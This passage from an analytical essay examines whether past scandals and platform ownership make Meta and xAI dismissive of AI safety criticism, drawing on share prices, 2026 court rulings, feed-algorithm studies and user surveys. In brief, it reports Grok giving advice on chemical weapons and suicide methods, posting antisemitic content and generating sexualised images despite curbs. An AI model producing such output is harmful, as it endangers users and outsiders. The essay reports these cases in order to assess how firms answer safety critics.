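Even so, the case suggests which AI criticisms could damage Meta most. If one of its chatbots harmed a teenager, people might reconsider the company's 2021 claim that journalists had misread its research on Instagram. A complaint that Meta hadn't tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon would give them no reason to revisit that claim.

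### Blaming a company and staying with it

These experiments measured something different from the stigma-licence study, in which investors reacted less to a company's later accounting errors, so the findings may not conflict. That study measured how far a company's share price fell on the day of the news. Lee and Kim asked about the shop's reputation only once, after the students had read both its history and the new story, so some of the gap in reputation may have existed before they read about the new leak.

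Suppose people rate a respected company at 5 out of 7 and a notorious one at 3. A new scandal lowers the respected company to 4 and the notorious one to 2.7. The notorious company ends up with the worse reputation, as Coombs would expect, but loses less, as the stigma licence implies. The example doesn't explain why the students also blamed the shop with earlier leaks more for the new leak, but people can blame a company more and still not be surprised by what it did.

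People can also blame a company and keep using its products. In an interview for BRINK's *Do Corporate Scandals Have Any Lasting Impact on Brand?*, Irina Surdu of the University of Warwick gave the example of Apple, whose suppliers have faced accusations of bad working conditions for years. She thought customers kept buying because they found Apple's products hard to replace. Facebook is also hard to replace, because a user who leaves has to persuade friends to leave too. Opinion surveys can therefore make a scandal look more damaging to a company than it is, and a better test is what investors, users and advertisers did afterwards.

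### What the scandals cost Meta

Facebook's shares fell by 15.1% in the two weeks after the Cambridge Analytica reports of March 2018 and by about 27% over that year, as Rapp and Harty reported in *Facebook shares are still up 20% in 2021* (2021). In 2019 they rose by more than 55%. An investor who held the shares through both years gained only about 13%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained about 21%. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that the scandal cost investors nothing, as people often claim.

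The scandal explains only part of that shortfall. The shares had their worst day in July 2018, when they fell 19% after Facebook forecast slower growth and higher costs. Some of those costs came from the security and privacy measures it had promised its critics, so investors were partly reacting to the cost of concessions. A manager could reasonably conclude that concessions are expensive too.

The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in July 2019 equaled about 26 days of the company's revenue that year. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, and its shares rose the next day. Rapp and Harty note that the shares fell by more than 8% in the two weeks after the penalty, but the overall American market fell by about half as much over the same period, during a trade dispute with China.

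The Haugen documents had a similarly unclear effect. The shares fell by 3.6% in the week when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing them and by more than 13% over the following month. An analyst told Rapp and Harty that the documents were only part of the reason for the fall, because investors were also worried about Apple's new limits on tracking iPhone users.

Meanwhile the business kept growing. Facebook's revenue rose by 211% between 2016 and 2020, and its monthly users rose from 2.1 billion at the end of 2017 to 2.9 billion at the end of 2021. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, for the first time, but by 2025 it had reached about $201 billion. These figures show that the scandals caused no loss large enough to threaten the company or to stand out in its accounts, though it might have grown faster without them.

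Advertisers made the most direct attempt to hurt Facebook financially. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Verizon, stopped advertising on Facebook at the urging of civil-rights groups that wanted stricter rules on hate speech. Facebook's shares fell by about 8% on 26 June, the day Unilever joined. But the company had more than eight million advertisers, most of them small businesses that relied on it to find customers, and its revenue between July and September was 22% higher than a year earlier.

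Yet Zuckerberg made concessions on the same day that the shares fell, announcing that Facebook would label newsworthy posts that broke its rules and ban more kinds of hateful advertising. He acted before anybody knew how little the boycott would cost, so the threat may have achieved more than the actual loss. A manager who remembers that he conceded before the cost turned out to be small may wait longer next time.

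*The impact of Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data scandal* (2024) tracked other American technology shares through the same period. They did better than expected in the three days after the news broke, so investors don't seem to have treated the leak as a problem for the whole industry. Some groups of technology shares fell after the congressional hearing, which would make sense if investors cared less about the leak than about how politicians might respond.

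### What the scandals cost X

X lost far more. Its advertising revenue in 2025 was 60% below the roughly $4.5 billion Twitter earned in 2021, its last full year as a listed company.

X's valuation fell even further and then appeared to recover. By late summer 2024 the investment firm Fidelity, which had helped finance Musk's $44 billion purchase, valued its stake at nearly 80% less than it had paid. In March 2025 xAI bought X in a deal that valued it at $45 billion including $12 billion of debt, close to the price Musk had paid. However, Musk controlled both companies and xAI paid with its own shares, so no outside buyer tested that price.

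The loss of advertisers is still poor evidence for the crisis-history effect. Twitter had been through several scandals by 2021, yet its advertising revenue grew by about 40% that year. The advertisers who left after Musk took over were responding to what X was doing at the time, and they might have left a platform with no past scandals just as quickly.

X's losses are also hard to reconcile with the view that managers discount criticism because they have learned that scandals cost little. Musk has learned that advertisers can cost X a lot of money, and he responded with lawsuits. He either expected to recover the money or cared more about something else.

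### Whether other companies pay

Meta may be unusually hard to hurt, so evidence from other companies is useful. Surdu's study covered almost 4,000 damaging events at companies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the World's Most Admired. Most had no effect on a company's reputation over time, even when they involved child labour. A company's reputation did suffer when a court found the company guilty, and events in its home country did more damage than events abroad.

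The sample came from a list of the most admired companies, which all have good reputations, so the study provides little evidence about how a new scandal affects a company with a bad reputation. It also measured reputation among investors and industry analysts, who may forgive things that users or parents would not.

Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, studied 225 accusations that multinational companies were involved in abuses such as forced labour. Over the five days around each first newspaper report, the average abnormal return was −0.15%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The spread of returns they report is consistent with anything from an average fall of about 0.7% to a rise of 0.4%. A 0.7% fall would take $7 billion off the value of a company worth $1 trillion. Almost two thirds of the accusations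 named many companies at once, which probably weakened the reaction to each.

A more serious difficulty for the crisis-history effect is that Engelen and colleagues dropped accusations that came too soon after an earlier one against the same company. This was statistically sensible, because they needed about a year without other accusations to estimate how a share normally behaves, but it removed the companies in which a bad record was most likely to matter.

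Their review of earlier research better explains the difference between Meta and X. Investors tend to punish a company heavily when its misconduct harms the people who do business with it, as accounting fraud does, and very little when it harms outsiders, as pollution does. Facebook's advertisers lost nothing when Cambridge Analytica took users' data, and Facebook could still find customers for them. X's advertisers were harmed because their brands appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, and they were free to leave.

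Most of the harms that AI safety researchers fear would happen to outsiders. For example, a model could help plan an attack that kills people who were never its developer's customers. If the pattern holds for AI, market pressure will do little to make a company publish safety tests unless its customers believe they could be harmed too. A bank that buys a model to handle its accounts might believe that, but a person chatting with Grok for amusement probably wouldn't.

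Dorfleitner and Piccoli (2026) report a more alarming result for companies in *Seeing is believing*. They followed the shares of twelve companies after Netflix released documentaries about their scandals. Three months later, the average abnormal return was −15.34%. All the scandals were already well known, so the fall suggests that an old scandal can hurt a company again when it reaches a new audience. One of the films, *The Social Dilemma* (2020), featured Facebook and Twitter. After its release, Facebook's abnormal return was −10.80% and Twitter's was only −0.14%.

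Twelve companies is a very small sample, and two of them account for nearly two thirds of the total fall. The clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch had an abnormal return of −72.20% and Boeing one of −49.60%, while the other ten fell by about 7% on average. Dorfleitner and Piccoli report that their main results hold without Abercrombie, and they checked for other events that might explain the falls. But much else can happen in three months. Abercrombie reported an unexpected loss about five weeks after its film came out, and its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. Two of the documentaries appeared on 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic.

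In these studies, bad publicity alone seldom does a large company lasting financial damage, whether its record is good or bad. Surdu's exception for companies that a court finds guilty matters more for Meta, because its cases took years to reach a verdict.

### Costs that arrive through the courts

In 2026 several courts decided what Meta should pay for its treatment of young people, and one revisited the Cambridge Analytica scandal. *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (KIOS, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury was the first to find that social media apps were defective products because of how they kept children hooked. The jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child, and held Meta responsible for 70% of it.

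| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Meta's cost |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, consumer protection | Jury verdict, 24 March | $375 million |
| Los Angeles, one young user | Jury verdict, 25 March | $4.2 million |
| New Mexico, public nuisance | Judge's ruling, 6 August | $567 million |
| State attorneys general, Oakland | Settlement, 26 August | About $17 billion over ten years |
| New Mexico, Cambridge Analytica | Jury verdict, 25 September | For the judge to set |

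The Los Angeles award is tiny for Meta, but thousands of similar claims are pending. If 2,000 of them succeeded for the same sum, Meta would owe $8.4 billion. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta has also said it will fight both of New Mexico's youth-harm judgments, which KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) put at a combined $942 million.

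The settlement in Oakland is much larger. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (PBS News, 2026) reported that it covered claims by 47 states. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gave a slightly lower maximum, and *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) counted 29 states and at most $16.68 billion. Meta denied wrongdoing, and its shares fell, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. Meta also agreed to product changes, which need the judge's approval. Teenagers in the participating states would have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent could lift, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

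At the end of 2021, a manager might have concluded that none of six past scandals had done lasting harm and estimated a 1/8 chance that the next one would. If two of the six later turn out to have done lasting harm, the same formula gives 3/8, and the expected cost of refusing rises from 5 to 15. He would have been wrong to refuse, even though he reasoned correctly from what he knew, because he counted the scandals as harmless before their damage had appeared.

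The delay also makes the bills easier to ignore. If Meta pays $17 billion in ten equal yearly instalments and can earn 8% a year on its money, the settlement is worth about $11.4 billion when it signs. Discounted to 2021, when the Haugen documents came out, it is worth about $7.8 billion, which is still a large sum but less than half the headline figure.

However, most of this money is for what Meta did to young users, and a company with no earlier scandals might have had to pay just as much. The payments support the crisis-history effect only if Meta's record made them larger. American courts generally don't let lawyers argue that a company broke the law this time because it has done so before. But lawyers can use earlier conduct to show what managers knew or intended, and a jury may impose heavier punitive damages for repeated similar misconduct.

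Meta's record with young users did matter in that way. The states alleged that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and concerns about body image while the company played down the risks in public. The Haugen documents covered the same subject, and the states began their investigation in 2021, the year she released them. The Los Angeles jury also concluded that executives had known of the danger and failed to protect Meta's youngest users. Coombs had listed knowing about a problem and delaying action on it among the worst positions for a company's reputation.

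New Mexico took Facebook to trial over the Cambridge Analytica scandal in September, more than eight years after newspapers broke the story. According to ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026), Facebook's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated, but the jury found more than 43 million violations. The state has asked for the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or about $215 billion, which is more than Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge is unlikely to award close to that much, and Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, doubted that the case would meaningfully hurt the company. Meta disputes the verdict.

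A bad record most clearly makes the next offence more expensive through legal orders. The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 to settle a privacy case, and its $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for breaking that order. Twitter had been under a similar order since 2011 and paid $150 million for breaking it in May 2022. Musk bought the company five months later and took on its legal obligations, including those orders, although he had played no part in the conduct that led to them.

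One such order, made by the New Mexico judge in the public-nuisance case, requires Meta to stop children in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). It lasts five years. If the order survives the appeal, any such exchange with a child there will put Meta in breach of it, while another developer whose chatbot has the same fault may face only bad publicity.

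The judge repeatedly cited the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230 as reasons he couldn't order changes to Meta's algorithm or its endless feeds. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. This protection may be weaker for AI, because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product, but the courts have not settled the question.

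Legislatures spread the consequences of a scandal across competing companies. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and several of their competitors, regardless of each company's record. A company whose scandals help to bring about such a law bears only part of the burden, and its better-behaved rivals bear the rest, which weakens its reason to avoid the next scandal.

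Large legal costs don't necessarily make a company more open to criticism. Meta's research into teenagers became evidence against it, and a company can avoid that by doing less research. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had restricted studies of children's safety in virtual reality after the Haugen leak, which Meta denied. A system card carries a similar risk because it lists dangers the developer knew about when it released a model. Refusing to write one is also risky if outside researchers have already warned the company, since a lawyer can show their warning to a jury. Running the tests and fixing any problems is the safest course legally, but it costs the most in the short run, and a manager who expects any lawsuit to take eight years may not choose it.

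## The view that owning a platform makes defiance pay

Lawsuits take years, and in the meantime a company that owns a social network can answer its critics in ways that most AI developers can't. People who make this argument often treat three claims as one. The owner can speak to the public without going through journalists. He can influence how many people see a criticism and how many see his reply. And his users may enjoy watching him defy his critics, so he gains from doing it. The first two would help Mark Zuckerberg as much as Elon Musk. The third might help only Musk, since it depends on who uses the platform and why.

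### Speaking to the public without journalists

By July 2024 Musk had more than 200 million followers on X, according to Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers. Social Media Today reported that he has more followers than any other user. He presents X as a replacement for the press. CJR, a journalism magazine, quoted him as saying that X's users "are the media now".

Musk didn't need to buy Twitter to get this access, because he already had more than 80 million followers when he made his offer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answers his critics on X without owning any of it. Critics also use the platform. OpenAI and Anthropic researchers posted their objections to the release of Grok 4 on X, and journalists then reported on them.

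Ownership does ensure that nobody can ban Musk's account, and it lets him promote his own products to users. According to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), X gave Grok a place on its navigation bar and included premium versions of it in some paid subscriptions. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer suspected this cross-promotion was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) credited new features and Musk's promotion for an earlier rise in Grok's monthly mobile revenue, after store fees, from $2.6 million in June 2025 to $6.8 million in August.

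Meta has far more of this kind of access. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults said they used Facebook and 50% Instagram, according to JCK's *Pew’s 2025 Social Media Report Shows Endurance of YouTube, Facebook*. The Dallas Express put the figure for X at 21%. Meta has also built its chatbot, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes this as the likely source of the billion monthly users that Meta claims for the chatbot.

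But people who see a company's product every day don't necessarily believe what the company says about its safety. Americans who open the Meta AI app spend about nine and a half minutes a day in it, compared with about 22 in ChatGPT, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from a firm that tracks apps. If reach alone made a company dismissive of criticism, Meta should be more dismissive than OpenAI.

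### Influence over what spreads

Each time a user opens X's main feed, For You, software starts with about 1,700 posts. It predicts how likely the user is to like, answer or share each one, ranks them by those predictions, and removes posts that are too old or that X considers unsafe. X published much of the code in 2023 and an updated version in 2025, although no law required it to.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, checked how much an outsider could learn from the 2025 release of about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision in the finished feed back to whatever produced it. In 13 places they reached a model, list or setting that X had not published, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The new version also uses Grok, xAI's own model, to label posts and to help moderate and rank them. Grok therefore helps decide how many people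 see a post that criticises xAI, and outsiders can't check how. Bekavac and Mayer did not find that X hides such criticism.

The feed may favour public quarrels without anybody at X intending it. When the researcher Solomon Messing examined the 2023 release, he found documentation that gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the original poster engaged with the reply. A post that a user has a 1% chance of replying to would therefore score as highly as one they have a 27% chance of liking. An insult from Musk might do very well under this rule. But the critic's post would also climb if Musk's followers replied to it to argue, so the criticism could reach people who would never otherwise have seen it. Messing warned that the release alone couldn't explain how the feed behaves, and X may have changed the weights since.

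There is better evidence that Musk has raised the reach of his own posts. In February 2023 he reportedly had about 80 engineers change the system after his post about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one by President Biden. Graham and Andrejevic looked for a second case by comparing Musk's account with those of prominent politicians and commentators from January to October 2024. They found that the numbers changed in mid-July, when he endorsed Donald Trump.

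| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

Musk's views therefore grew about 52% more than those of the other accounts. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* put his extra boost at about 6.4 million views. The figures also imply that likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the others, as would happen if X had begun showing his posts to people less keen on them.

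The same pattern would also appear if more people had become curious about Musk. He endorsed Trump on the day of the assassination attempt, and then became one of the campaign's largest donors. The study's abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a shift that affected every account examined. Graham and Andrejevic said nobody could be sure of the cause without access to X's systems.

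A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about the feed as a whole. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed the experiment. X had no part in it.

The algorithm changed opinions among the 1,206 participants who had previously used the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, though their party loyalties did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues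 think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off.

The feed's effect on journalism matters more for AI developers than its effect on opinions of Trump. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, which is X's default and which three quarters of the participants had been using. A researcher who relies on a newspaper to report her complaint about xAI will therefore reach fewer people on X. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reviewed earlier audits, some of which found that X's algorithm showed users fewer links to other websites, so a researcher who posts a link to her findings will also reach fewer people.

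This treatment of the news wasn't aimed at AI researchers, and not all of the feed's political tilt began with Musk. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's first feed algorithm, from 2016, already favoured right-wing content. Other audits had different results, and some found that the algorithm pushed centrist posts to partisan users. The experiment took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump and two years before X built Grok into the feed.

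In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Although people have taken this as good news about Meta, it doesn't rule out that Meta's feeds influence people who start using them, since switching the algorithm off had no effect on X either. Meta could soon face the same conflict of interest as xAI, because Zuckerberg told investors that it was working on merging language models with the systems that choose what users see.

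Musk has also used Grok against the press. In February 2025 he posted a screenshot in which Grok called the technology news outlet The Information "garbage" and recommended X instead. NBC News asked Grok about the same outlet and repeatedly got a favourable answer. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked an earlier version of Grok about Germany's coming elections and found that most of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream news organisations. The screenshot is therefore better evidence of how Musk wanted people to see the press than of how Grok usually described it.

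However, Grok rarely sent users to journalists' work. CJR gave Grok-3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked for the source of each, and Grok-3 cited the original article correctly nine times. CJR couldn't say whether the failures were deliberate, and other companies' chatbots also make many mistakes about news.

### When defiance pays

Suppose a platform has 100 users who care how its owner treats his critics. Some support him when he mocks a critic and others dislike it. Defiance pays when

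supporters' share × gain per supporter > opponents' share × loss per opponent

If an act of defiance gains him one unit for each of 40 supporters and loses him one for each of 60 opponents, it leaves him 20 units worse off. If 35 of the opponents then leave, supporters make up 40 of the remaining 65, or about 62%, and the same act leaves him 15 units better off.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Result of one act |
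|---|---|---|---|
| Before anybody leaves | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| After 20 opponents leave | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| After 35 opponents leave | 40 | 25 | +15 |

In this example, defiance benefits the owner only because the users who disliked it have left, not because anyone has changed their mind, and their departure was itself a loss. If each user is worth 10 units a year, the owner loses 350 units a year when 35 leave. At 15 units per act, the owner would need 24 acts of defiance a year to make up for that. Musk could do that many in a week, but his supporters would probably value the twentieth insult less than the first.

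An owner whose opponents have already left his platform can disregard that loss when he decides how to answer the next critic, unless politeness would bring them back. An owner who still has all his users should consider everyone who might leave. Defiance may therefore make financial sense for Musk and restraint for Zuckerberg, even if they care equally about money and mind criticism equally.

Strength of feeling can matter as much as numbers. If each supporter benefited the owner twice as much as each opponent harmed him, he would gain from defiance with 40 supporters and 60 opponents, even before anyone left. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Musk gets the applause, but when an advertiser leaves X, the company's other shareholders lose money along with him.

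### Who uses X now

Three surveys show that X's audience has moved towards Musk's politics. Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2025) found that in 2023 the share of Democrats who used the platform was 14 points higher than the share of Republicans. By 2025, 25% of Republicans used it, compared with 22% of Democrats.

Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, gives the most detailed account. He used a national survey conducted around each presidential election, which interviewed 7,449 people after the vote in 2020 and 4,964 in 2024. It asked how they had voted and how often they visited and posted on Twitter and Facebook. In 2020 Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 56 points in posts on Twitter. By 2024 Republican voters led by about 17, a swing of about 73 points.

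By those figures, excluding voters for other candidates, Republicans wrote about 22% of posts in 2020 and a little under 60% in 2024. On the crude assumption that Republicans support Musk and Democrats oppose him, defiance went from a clear loss to a gain if the stakes are equal. The 2024 share is also close to the 62% in the example.

However, X's users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. Some Democrats had left, but many others stopped posting and kept visiting. An owner who judges public opinion from the replies to his posts will therefore overestimate his support. He may believe that defiance benefits him even when most of the people who see it dislike it, and they can still close their accounts or ignore the advertisements.

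The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 American adults about X between 24 February and 2 March 2025. Its *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics* (2025) reported that the share of Republican users who said the platform was good for American democracy had risen steeply since 2021, while the share of Democratic users who said so had fallen. Among users who posted about politics there, 54% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said a major reason was that their views felt welcome.

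These answers don't show that anyone likes defiance. A conservative may enjoy X because nobody removes his posts, and not care whom Musk insults. The share of Republicans who used social media in general for news also rose, from 45% in 2021 to 55% in 2025, while the Democratic share stayed at 52%, according to Mediaite's *‘Republicans Have Taken Over X’*. Some of the newcomers would probably have joined X under another owner.

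X's audience has also shrunk. X was the only platform in Pew's other 2025 survey that had lost American users since 2021, though the share of adults using it fell only from 23% to 21%. Social Media Today reported, based on X's own filing, that the platform lost 11 million monthly users in Europe in the second half of 2025, almost 15% of its total there.

### Whether Grok gained from its scandals

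If the audience rewards defiance, the number of people using Grok should rise or hold steady after a scandal. The figures appear at first to support this.

| Period | Scandal | Change in use | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Daily iOS downloads up from 52,000 to 197,000 | Launch of Grok 4 |
| January 2026 | Sexualised images | US market share up from 14% to 17.8% | The image tool itself; promotion on X |
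| February–April 2026 | X limits the image tool | Monthly downloads down from over 20 million to 8.3 million | Fewer free features |
| August 2026 | None as large | US downloads up 16.6% | Launch of Grok 4.6 |

The figures for July 2025 are almost useless as a test, because the antisemitic posts appeared on 8 July and xAI launched Grok 4 the next day. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* treated the growth as coming despite the scandal. Other product launches also raised downloads. When xAI added animated companions on 14 July, downloads rose by 40% in a day, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with "Waifu" Companion* (2025). When Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, American downloads had their first monthly rise since January, according to Apptopia.

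The January scandal is harder to dismiss. Grok's American market share had been 1.9% a year earlier and had grown by about 1.1 points a month since then, but in January it grew by 3.8 points. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), which also used Apptopia's data, gave lower figures for the share of daily users but a similar rise, from 12% to 15.2%. In February, just after the product had caused worldwide outrage, an xAI executive celebrated it at a staff meeting, saying that users had made 6 billion images in 30 days, six times a figure that Google had recently published for its own tool.

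But people who download a tool to make sexualised images want the images, and need not have any opinion about how xAI treats its critics. Downloads fell by nearly 60% by April, after X restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users, which fits this explanation. The drop could reflect the new price as much as the new limits. Either way, weak safeguards seem to have attracted these users more than defiance did, and a developer without a social network could attract them in the same way. If so, xAI loses customers directly when it adds safety measures, which gives it a reason to resist critics that is unrelated to past scandals or to winning approval for defiance.

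The gain didn't last. Grok's American daily users fell by 28.2% between April and early summer, according to Blacker, and its market share was down to 8.7% in June, lower than before the scandal on either set of figures. Most of the users who left were casual ones, so the share of frequent users grew, to 57% of those who remained. X, too, had been left with a smaller but more committed audience.

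### Whether Meta's users reward defiance

Törnberg's survey suggests that Meta's audience hasn't changed in the way that would make defiance worthwhile. Posting on Facebook fell by nearly half between 2020 and 2024, about as much as on X, so Musk may be less responsible for the overall decline at X than people suppose. But on Facebook both parties' voters posted less, and the political balance moved only slightly towards Republicans.

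That survey ended before January 2025, when Zuckerberg withdrew fact-checking in the United States and loosened Meta's rules on what users could post. From February to June 2025, Pew surveyed Americans about which platforms they use. It found no sign of a surge of approval for Facebook or that people had abandoned it, and MediaPost described its use as relatively stable over recent years. Such a broad measure would miss a good deal, since people who open Facebook once a week count as users whatever they think of its moderation.

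Meta AI has grown without help from public quarrels. Its share of daily chatbot users in the United States rose from 15% in June 2026 to 18% in July. In August it overtook Google's Gemini among mobile apps, at 17.7% to 17.2%. Most of Meta's users probably come for their friends, and a fight with a researcher gives them no reason to stay longer. Because Facebook is so large, it also loses more when opponents leave. With the equal stakes assumed in the example, a platform with 60 opponents for every 40 supporters should avoid defiance, and Zuckerberg has not accepted the losses that would come from driving those opponents away.

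### How a platform exposes its owner

Owning a platform can also help the critics. Grok answers users publicly from its own account on X, so anyone who finds a bad answer can link to it. If a chatbot misbehaves in a private conversation, the public may hear of it only through a leak or a lawsuit, and may doubt the evidence. Musk's screenshot about The Information was open to the same doubt, since NBC News could only ask the question again and report a different result.

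False answers on a platform also reach more people, which attracts powerful critics. In August 2024, after reports that Grok had given wrong deadlines for getting onto the ballot, the chief election officials of five American states asked Musk to fix it. Grok then began its answers to election questions with a link to Vote.gov, a government website. During the January 2026 scandal, X's curbs stopped Grok's public account from producing the sexualised images, but Reuters found in February that the chatbot itself still made them. Publicity did influence the company, which acted first where the failure was easiest to see, but it didn't get the same fault fixed in private use.

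Platform laws create duties that a chatbot developer wouldn't otherwise have. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include X, Facebook and Instagram. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children or elections. Regulators can make them explain how their feeds work, and approved researchers can ask for data that isn't public. Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission, which enforces the law, has opened a formal investigation into Grok. Because Musk built Grok into X, a fault in the chatbot can become a breach of X's duties as a platform.

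The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data. A platform can escape the strictest rules if it falls below 45 million monthly users in Europe. X's reported decline implies that it had about 63 million there at the end of 2025, so two more losses of 11 million would take it below that threshold.

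Advertisers can also object, and X has already lost many of them. Apple and Google can object too, and most people install X, Facebook and Grok through their app stores. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, both companies removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters. Apple let Parler back that May, after Parler tightened moderation on iPhones. Parler's users liked defiance at least as much as X's users do, but that did little to help Parler resist the app stores. X would be harder to remove because it has far more users and an owner who would probably sue.

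Most of this exposure concerns what users can see, so it helps the older kind of critic more than it helps AI safety researchers. The European duty to assess risks, however, comes closer to what the researchers want.

### Whether the audience would turn on safety researchers

An audience that enjoys attacks on journalists may not enjoy attacks on AI safety researchers. Americans disagree about the press along party lines. The Pew Research Center found that 60% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were highly concerned about press freedoms. Worry about AI is more widely shared, by too many people to come from one party. According to Apptopia, Pew found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021.

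Musk has encouraged this worry himself. In 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. The next year he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which now grades xAI, and in 2023 he signed its open letter asking developers to pause. In August 2024 he supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans. A follower who took this seriously could reasonably side with the researchers when they ask xAI for its safety tests.

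It wouldn't take many such followers to change the calculation. In the example, 40 supporters and 25 opponents remain on the platform. If eight supporters side with the researchers, opponents outnumber supporters 33 to 32, and the owner no longer gains from defiance. If supporters lose interest instead of switching sides, 15 would have to do so before the two groups were equal.

Musk can get round this by treating a safety complaint as an attack by the press. Most people hear of such complaints through journalists, and xAI's standard reply to reporters is "Legacy Media Lies", whatever they ask about. He can also describe safety rules as censorship, which is plausible when the rules concern which political opinions a chatbot may express, but much less so when researchers ask whether the chatbot will explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

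The most likely reaction among X's users may be indifference, since a quarrel over a missing system card is less entertaining than one with a television network. Musk would then gain or lose little with them by defying critics. His decision would depend instead on what the safety tests cost, whether a law or a customer requires them, and how he feels about the person asking.

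## How the firms answered criticism of their frontier safety practices

xAI had to make that decision in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a system card and researchers at rival developers complained in public. It published a card six weeks later. Meta drew fewer complaints of this kind by name, but graders spent 2025 telling it to test more, publish more and answer their questions, and in 2026 it did a good part of what they asked.

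Firms often begin with one reply and end with another, so the table gives both. "Dismissal" covers polite refusals as well as open defiance.

| Firm | Criticism or request | First reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety framework overdue (May 2025) | Silence | Quiet concession after three months |
| xAI | No system card for Grok 4 (July 2025) | Silence | Quiet concession after six weeks |
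| xAI | Framework too weak to stop a release (September 2025) | Silence | A rewrite in December that left the gap open |
| xAI | Say who decides, and test more widely (December 2025) | Dismissal | No defined decision-maker by June 2026 |
| Meta | Sign the EU's code of practice (July 2025) | Dismissal | No change by July 2026 |
| Meta | Test more and publish more (December 2025) | Silence | Announced concession after four months |
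| Meta | Answer the AI Safety Index survey (December 2025) | Silence | Quiet concession within six months |

Criticism may not have caused these changes, since a new law, a new manager or a plan the firm already had could also explain several of them.

### Grok 4 and its missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to the entry in Microsoft's catalogue of models, Microsoft's *Grok 4*. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read weblog, pointed out the next day that it had no model card. The complaint spread the following week. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quoted Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, who had hesitated to criticise a competitor. He objected that xAI had released no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that outsiders couldn't tell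 whether it had received any safety training. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless".

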